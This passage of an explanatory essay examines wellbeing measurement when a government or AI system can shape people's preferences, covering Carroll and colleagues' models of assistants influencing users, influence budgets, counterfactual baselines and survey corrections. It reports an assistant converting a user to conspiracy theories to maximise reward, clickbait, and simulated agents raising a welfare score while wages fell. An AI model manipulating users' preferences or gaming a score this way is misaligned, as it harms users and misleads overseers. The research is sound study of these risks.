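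Pettigrew refuses to let officials fill the gap with their own ideas. He objects to a government with great power over her life helping to shape her ends, and he compares such nudges to party propaganda in schools. He doesn't claim that the nudges would violate her autonomy, since nobody is the sole author of their own ends and she might endorse the new ones on reflection. His objection is close to Williams's Critical Theory Principle, though he applies it to influence that involves no coercion.

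The proposal works best for a single nudge to an adult who already has views about her future. A government that runs the schools can also change the weights. If teachers persuade the villager that her present wishes are childish and that her older self will know better, w might fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The score for city life then rises from 5 to 6.5 and passes the score for village life, although she hasn't changed her rating of either life.

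### Eight goals for an assistant

Designers of AI systems must answer the same question mathematically. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an assistant whose user's preferences, beliefs and mood can change while it works. At step t, the assistant takes an action aₜ, which moves the world from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁. The user scores that step according to θₜ, which stands for her preferences, beliefs and mood at the time. Most training methods assume that θ never changes. If it can change, designers must decide which θ should score each step.

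One candidate is to add up the user's scores as she gives them:

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him one, he scores it −100. But it converts him, and he scores every later one +100. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, converting him maximizes his total score.

The numbers alone don't show what is wrong with that. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. For example, the same scores could describe a good teacher whose pupil hates reading lessons until he can read. Before-and-after ratings also can't distinguish indoctrination from what happened to the women of Andhra Pradesh, who became discontented after a government programme but would not have gone back.

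Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals, and each fails in some case.

| Goal | Whose scores count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as she is at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The user as she is at the end | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, works to keep him one |
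| Natural shifts reward | The user as she would have been at each step without the system | Gives up on helping her develop beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user as she is at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how she changes | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user now, for the next step only | Shows clickbait, which costs her trust later |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that designers consider correct | Designers have to decide which is correct |
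| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Several of these goals resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that plan ahead to raise engagement are closest to the real-time goal. Standard training on human ratings is closest to the final goal, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

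The initial goal can serve a person badly, even though the system gains nothing by changing scores that it will never use. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though poetry wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial ambition urges him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

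Making the system more short-sighted doesn't help either. A system that looks only one step ahead leaves Bob alone, because converting him takes time to pay off, but it also shows clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple model in which the user can change once and never change back. A system that adds up real-time scores and plans far enough ahead will make the change if it can get better average scores afterwards than it ever could without the change.

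ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt at a safe goal. It would forbid an assistant from talking the villager into moving, because her earlier self rates the city at 3 and the village at 6. This protects strongly against manipulation, but it would also let the boy who hates reading lessons refuse them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or judge which influences are acceptable. They remain hopeful because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do so.

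### Judging by what people would have wanted

The natural shifts goal is the most promising for the circularity, because the system cannot gain by changing the standard it has to meet. It relies on a *counterfactual baseline*, meaning what people would have wanted or reported without the system's influence. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy for riggable learning uses the same idea. Carroll and other researchers had applied it to recommender systems in 2022, under the name of *natural preference shifts*. It allows people's preferences to change, as long as they change as they would have done anyway:

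Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | the system does nothing) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

The inner sum covers everyone the user might have become by step t without the system, weighted by how likely each was.

The baseline works well for the four policies in the report formula. Suppose that without any policy, people's aspiration would have stayed at 4 and their use of the scale would not have changed. Judging each outcome by that standard gives 5 + (outcome − 4).

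| | Reported | Judged by the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 |
| Policy A (clinics) | 7 | 7 |
| Policy B (censorship) | 7 | 5 |
| Policy C (schools) | 4 | 7 |
| Policy D (telephone survey) | 7 | 5 |

Censorship and the change of survey method no longer look like improvements, and the schools no longer look like a failure. But the schools score only as well as the clinics, because teaching people to want better things adds nothing to the score under this baseline, while Berggren's model treats it as valuable in itself.

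Relying on the judgement people would have made without the influence also doesn't help the poet. He would have kept wanting to write without the assistant, so an assistant that follows that preference still pushes him into a life he hates.

People may also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call *preference-change preferences* in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. A woman might be happy for a teacher to change her taste in music but object if an advertiser did so, even if she ended up liking the same songs. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model can't express such preferences directly.

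Franklin and colleagues argue that choosing to go by what people would want with full information and time to reflect already depends on people's preferences about their preferences, since some feel that their true wishes emerge in moments of emotion rather than calm. A government that has taught its citizens to distrust their anger has influenced which of their judgements they would regard as their own.

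### A budget for influence

Designers could limit how far a system changes people without deciding which changes are good. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would let a system pursue people's wellbeing only within certain limits, one of which is a budget for influence. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀. The gap at time t is

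Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where d is some measure of distance. The gaps added up over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a maximum δ.

Suppose policy B lowers aspirations by half a point a year for four years, when they would otherwise have stayed at 4. The yearly gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5, so a budget of 4 would stop the censorship in its fourth year. Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as a limit on speed, but as written it caps the size of the gap at any time, so a slow drift would break it as well as a sudden jump.

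A budget measures how far people have moved but not in which direction. If the schools of policy C raise aspirations by three points over the same four years, the gaps add up to 7.5, so any budget large enough for the schools would also permit the censorship. The limits also compare averages, so a platform that led half its users to hope for two points more and the other half for two points less would appear to have had no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence avoids this because it covers the whole range of ways preferences might develop.

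Besides the budget, Kanwal and Tran require that a system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. Policy B would probably violate this condition, since people's beliefs about other regions would become more and more out of date. Kanwal and Tran also require that people endorse what has happened when they look back at the end, which on its own has the same weakness as Sunstein's test. The conditions are more convincing together, because a system that won people's endorsement by misleading them would still violate the condition on beliefs.

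### When life without the system is no better guide

If officials judged by what the women of Andhra Pradesh would have wanted without the awareness programme, they would conclude that clean water mattered little to those women. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, and that intervening may then be necessary to protect people's agency. Officials could instead imagine what people would want in a life free of those influences, but they would need an account of which influences are oppressive. Citizens would have the same reasons to ask who wrote that account as to ask who wrote a list of capabilities.

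It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a state. A company can switch off its chatbot, but if a government closed its schools and broadcasters, families, employers and churches would shape people's hopes instead. The choice of baseline changes the verdict on policy B. If the baseline is the same government without censorship, people's aspiration would be 4, and the baseline score is 5. If the baseline is no government at all, people might hope only for safety. If their aspiration were then 1, the baseline score would be 8, higher than the 7 they report. A government that chose its own baseline would have good reason to prefer the second.

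Carroll and colleagues advise designers to be more cautious about influence where they can't easily define inaction. A company can follow this advice by not launching a product, but a government has to teach children something.

The baseline is hardest to estimate for the systems that most need one. A platform can withhold a feature from some users and see how their preferences develop, although those users will still talk to people who have the feature. A national government can rarely do this with its schools or its news, and accidents like Dresden's poor television reception are uncommon. Where one system reaches everyone, researchers must compare its citizens with foreigners or earlier generations, who differ in many other ways. People who have lived under the system since birth also have no earlier judgement to compare with their current one.

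## Measurements that do not depend on the system being judged

Officials who cannot observe life without the system can still look for separate evidence about people's outcomes, their aspirations and how they use the answer scale.

### Records

Records such as death rates, children's heights and household incomes would show improvement under policy A's clinics and policy C's schools, but not under policy B's censorship or policy D's telephone interviews.

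Records of rights can also reveal how a government influences people. Policy B leaves food, health and schooling unchanged but stops broadcasters from carrying certain news, so an index of press freedom would fall. The main weakness is that governments keep most of the records and can redefine what they count, as Britain did with unemployment. Figures that a visiting researcher can check, such as children's heights, are safer.

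### Asking what would be enough

Economists measure aspirations by asking people for the smallest income their household would need to make ends meet. Bernard van Praag and his colleagues in Leiden found that this figure rises with people's own income. Stutzer later found that Swiss people who named higher figures were less satisfied with their lives.

People answer in money, so a change in how they use the 0 to 10 scale should not affect the result. A household that used to say it needed 2,000 a month might say 1,200 after ten years of policy B, but would still say 2,000 under policy D. Income is only one thing people hope for, so a ministry would need similar questions about clinics and schools, such as how far away the nearest doctor should be.

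Prati and Senik warn that higher reported satisfaction doesn't prove that people feel better. Someone who needs less than before and reports more satisfaction may be happier, or she may be rating the same feelings more generously.

### Imaginary lives and grey circles

An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an imaginary person, whose life respondents rate on the same scale as their own. Suppose Maria has a steady job, a bad back and two close friends. If people give her life a 5 in a web survey and a 7 by telephone, an analyst can subtract 2 from the telephone answers, and the gain under policy D disappears. Such corrections can reverse a result. Women usually report higher wellbeing than men in the Gallup poll, but one study found that women also rate imaginary lives higher, and that after correction their wellbeing was lower than men's.

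In *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, a review of research on wellbeing surveys, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) explain that using ratings of Maria to correct people's ratings of themselves requires two assumptions. Everyone must think Maria's description shows the same level of wellbeing, and each person must use the scale the same way for her as for themselves. But people may fill in missing details from their own lives, or differ in how much they sympathise with her. Formal tests have generally rejected the assumptions, though the corrected figures may still be better than the raw ones.

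Vignettes have another problem when a government has lowered people's hopes, because people may judge Maria by their new standard. If her outcome is 4, people under policy B would then give her 5 + (4 − 2) = 7, the same rating as people under policy D. The correction would remove the gain under both policies, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

Questions unrelated to people's lives can measure how they use rating scales without depending on the system being judged. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked 3,358 online workers to rate things like the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100. Censorship should not change how dark a circle looks. People who gave high ratings to these items also tended to rate their own lives highly, so part of the difference in wellbeing reports came from how people use scales. Correcting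 for this hardly changed the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age or income, but it changed several of the links between anxiety and such characteristics.

The researchers estimate that such general habits account for about three-fifths of the differences in how people use scales. The other two-fifths are specific to the subject, and policy D's shift could well be of that kind. Someone who hides her unhappiness from an interviewer has no reason to distort her rating of a circle, and an interviewer cannot show her a circle by telephone. Giving half the sample the web form and the other half the telephone interview in the same week would be simpler and would reveal the two-point gap directly. In their review, Benjamin and colleagues recommend that survey designers randomise such choices more often.

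*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) finds that most people treat the steps of the scale as equal or nearly equal, and that departures from this have little to do with social or demographic traits. This is reassuring for comparisons between groups, but checking for equal steps would not detect the effect of policy D, which adds two points to everybody's answer and leaves the spacing unchanged.

Researchers have also used ratings of other people's lives to test whether adaptation is real. Patients with a certain disease rated life with it higher than healthy people did, but both groups rated life with other diseases similarly. If the patients had only begun to give higher ratings in general, they should have rated life with the other diseases higher too.

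### Remembering last year

Prati and Senik correct for scale shifts by asking people how satisfied they used to be. If the whole scale has moved up or down without stretching, the formula in Prati and Senik's presentation is

hₜ = LSₜ + Σₙ (LSₙ₋₁ − RLSₙ,ₙ₋₁) − t × m̄

Here hₜ is corrected satisfaction in year t, and LSₜ is the satisfaction people reported that year. RLSₙ,ₙ₋₁ is the rating that people in year n give to the year before, and the sum runs from year 1 to year t. The last term allows for an average memory error of m̄ a year. Without it, an error of 0.1 a year would distort the result by one point after ten years.

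Suppose people remember accurately. People under policy D rated their satisfaction 5 last year and rate it 7 now. On the scale as they now use it, last year was also a 7, so their corrected satisfaction is 7 + (5 − 7) = 5.

Under policy B, the result depends on how people judge last year. Someone who recalls feeling only moderately satisfied will say 5, and her corrected score stays at 7. Someone who pictures last year's circumstances and judges them by today's lower hopes will say 7, and her corrected score falls to 5.

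| | Report | Corrected, if people recall their feelings | Corrected, if people re-judge their old circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Policy B | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Policy C | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Policy D | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The last column matches the scores from the counterfactual baseline because both methods judge the old and new circumstances by a single standard. Easterlin thought people re-judge their old circumstances. Prati and Senik assume that people remember their feelings and that the scale has changed, but they concede that the data fit both accounts and that no study has definitively separated them.

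They do have evidence that the scale changes. Most of their survey respondents said that what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed over time. During the 2020 lockdowns, reported satisfaction barely changed worldwide, but their corrected measure fell. Life events also explain 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in corrected scores as in raw ones. Having a child is associated with lower raw satisfaction but higher corrected satisfaction, though this may be because parents judge their childless years by values they acquired as parents.

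Fabian suggests asking people how satisfied they were in the past and what number they think they would have given at the time. Both answers rely on the same memory of the situation, so a gap between them points to a change in how people use the scale.

### Informing people and comparing them

Researchers could also test policy B by showing the blocked news to a random sample and surveying them again some months later. If the sample's hopes returned to 4, their reports would fall from 7 to 5. If they still answered 7, critics would have to accept that their contentment did not depend on ignorance. Chen and Yang ran a similar experiment on trust in government in Beijing. But in any such experiment somebody has to choose what participants learn, and a selection of foreign success stories could make people discontented with a decent government. The experiment could also make participants unhappier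 without giving them a clinic.

A *staggered introduction* starts a programme in some places before others, so the late starters serve as a comparison group. Suppose reports rise from 5 to 7 in the first districts to get clinics, and from 5 to 5.5 in districts still waiting, because the harvest was good everywhere. The clinics then account for 1.5 points. The comparison shows what a programme did to reports but not how. If a government introduced censorship region by region, the same design would show that censorship raises reported satisfaction. In New Zealand, researchers compared people who had won a lottery for the right to immigrate with people who had lost. The winners' real incomes rose greatly, but their reported wellbeing did not. The researchers attributed this to the winners using the scale differently, but Prati and Senik point out that higher aspirations would also explain it.

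A survey body that the government does not control protects the figures from the manipulation that Frey and Gallus describe. If the body also kept its method unchanged, it would expose policy D by continuing to find an average of 5, but it would not expose policy B. An independent survey can still have a low response rate. Only 17 per cent of those approached took part in the wellbeing survey of Britain's Office for National Statistics in early 2023.

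### What the checks reveal about the four policies

If each check worked perfectly, the results would be as follows.

| Check | Start | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official wellbeing report | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Outcome, from records | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Aspiration, from direct questions | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Scale shift, from randomised survey methods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
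| Report after people see news of other regions | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Independent survey with an unchanged method | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Records distinguish policies A and C, which improved people's lives, from B and D, which did not. Answers to questions about aspirations distinguish B from D and explain the low wellbeing reports under C.

Real measurements would be much less tidy. A child's height and a minimum income can't be subtracted from each other because they are in different units, so the checks can show which parts of the formula have moved, but only roughly how far. A government that controls the news may also refuse to allow the checks.

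None of the checks can settle whether policy B is a gain, because a hedonist and a capability theorist could accept every figure in the table and still disagree.

A survey of people's priorities would not settle it either. Benjamin and colleagues describe a study in which American adults chose between imagined situations that differed in some of 136 aspects of life and society. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power in their country mattered most to them. They would presumably have disliked policy B, but a population that had grown up under it might have chosen differently.

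### Predicting satisfaction instead of asking

A language model could estimate people's satisfaction without asking them, which might seem to avoid the circularity. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, using data from 64,000 World Values Survey participants, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. They gave four models each person's income, health, job, sense of freedom and other details, and asked them to rate that person's satisfaction from 0 to 10.

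The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other answers in the same survey. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also far weaker than today's, so newer ones may well do better.

More worryingly, the errors were largest for people who rated their lives 4 or lower, the group that the OECD asks governments to count. The models gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom, and three of the four gave too much to education. They also understated the differences between countries. Adjusted for personal circumstances, national satisfaction levels ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the predictions mostly stayed within half a point of it. Telling Claude that people in sub-Saharan Africa are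 typically less satisfied reduced its errors there, but also changed its predictions for countries the researchers had not mentioned.

The researchers also gave the models fabricated research papers, in which hearing unicorn voices raised life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion lowered it. Three of the four models changed their predictions to match, even for similar fantasies the papers did not cover.

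Better models would remove many of these errors but not the circularity. A model that predicted people's answers perfectly would predict a 7 under policy B, because that is the answer people would give. A model based only on people's circumstances might leave the score at 5, but it would in effect be an index of records whose weights nobody had chosen openly. It would have learned those weights from earlier reports and from what people have written about good lives, and a government that controls the press can influence both. Relying on predictions would also deprive people like the fishing villagers of a chance to tell officials about their mistakes.

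### Welfare measures proposed for AI policy in 2026

Several 2026 proposals would judge AI by its effect on human welfare. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking EU AI policy* that AI companies seeking public subsidies should have to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and that governments should hold the companies to those predictions. They base happiness on good relationships, competence and autonomy, and list flattering chatbots as a threat to autonomy.

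Making companies commit to a prediction is a safeguard, because they can't wait to see which indicator improves and then cite that one. But the proposal's outline doesn't name an independent body to do the measuring or a comparison group. Without these, a company could take credit for an improvement it didn't cause, or meet its target by lowering what its users expect. Measuring autonomy offers no protection if companies do it by asking people whether their actions feel like their own, because people who have been successfully manipulated still feel that way.

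*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes a score that regulators could calculate from official statistics. The score multiplies agency, which depends partly on whether wages cover the cost of living; wellbeing, which rises as automation gives workers more time for family and rest; and economic stability. Lowering people's hopes would not raise the score directly, although Kandasamy would set the weights on family and rest using surveys of how people feel about their time.

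The score can still rise while workers lose agency and income. Kandasamy ran a simulated economy with low redistribution, in which software agents learned by trial and error to maximise the score. They automated 30 to 40 hours of work a week. The wellbeing component more than doubled, agency fell to about 0.7 and wages dropped below the living-wage floor, yet the total rose to between 1.4 and 1.7. Multiplying the components was meant to stop a high one from making up for a low one, but it does so only when the low one is close to zero. With wellbeing at 2.2, agency at 0.7 and stability at 1, the score is 1.54. Kandasamy therefore wants regulators to enforce a minimum level of redistribution regardless of the score.

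*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) addresses the circularity most directly. Ruan argues that people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare, because an AI system may satisfy wants that it helped to create. He defines a system's value as what it adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without the system. He also sets critical thresholds, and gains elsewhere can't make up for falling below them. Evaluators would have to state their baseline, whom they are counting and who has the right to decide. Ruan leaves the measurements for later work, and the results will depend heavily on who chooses the baseline.
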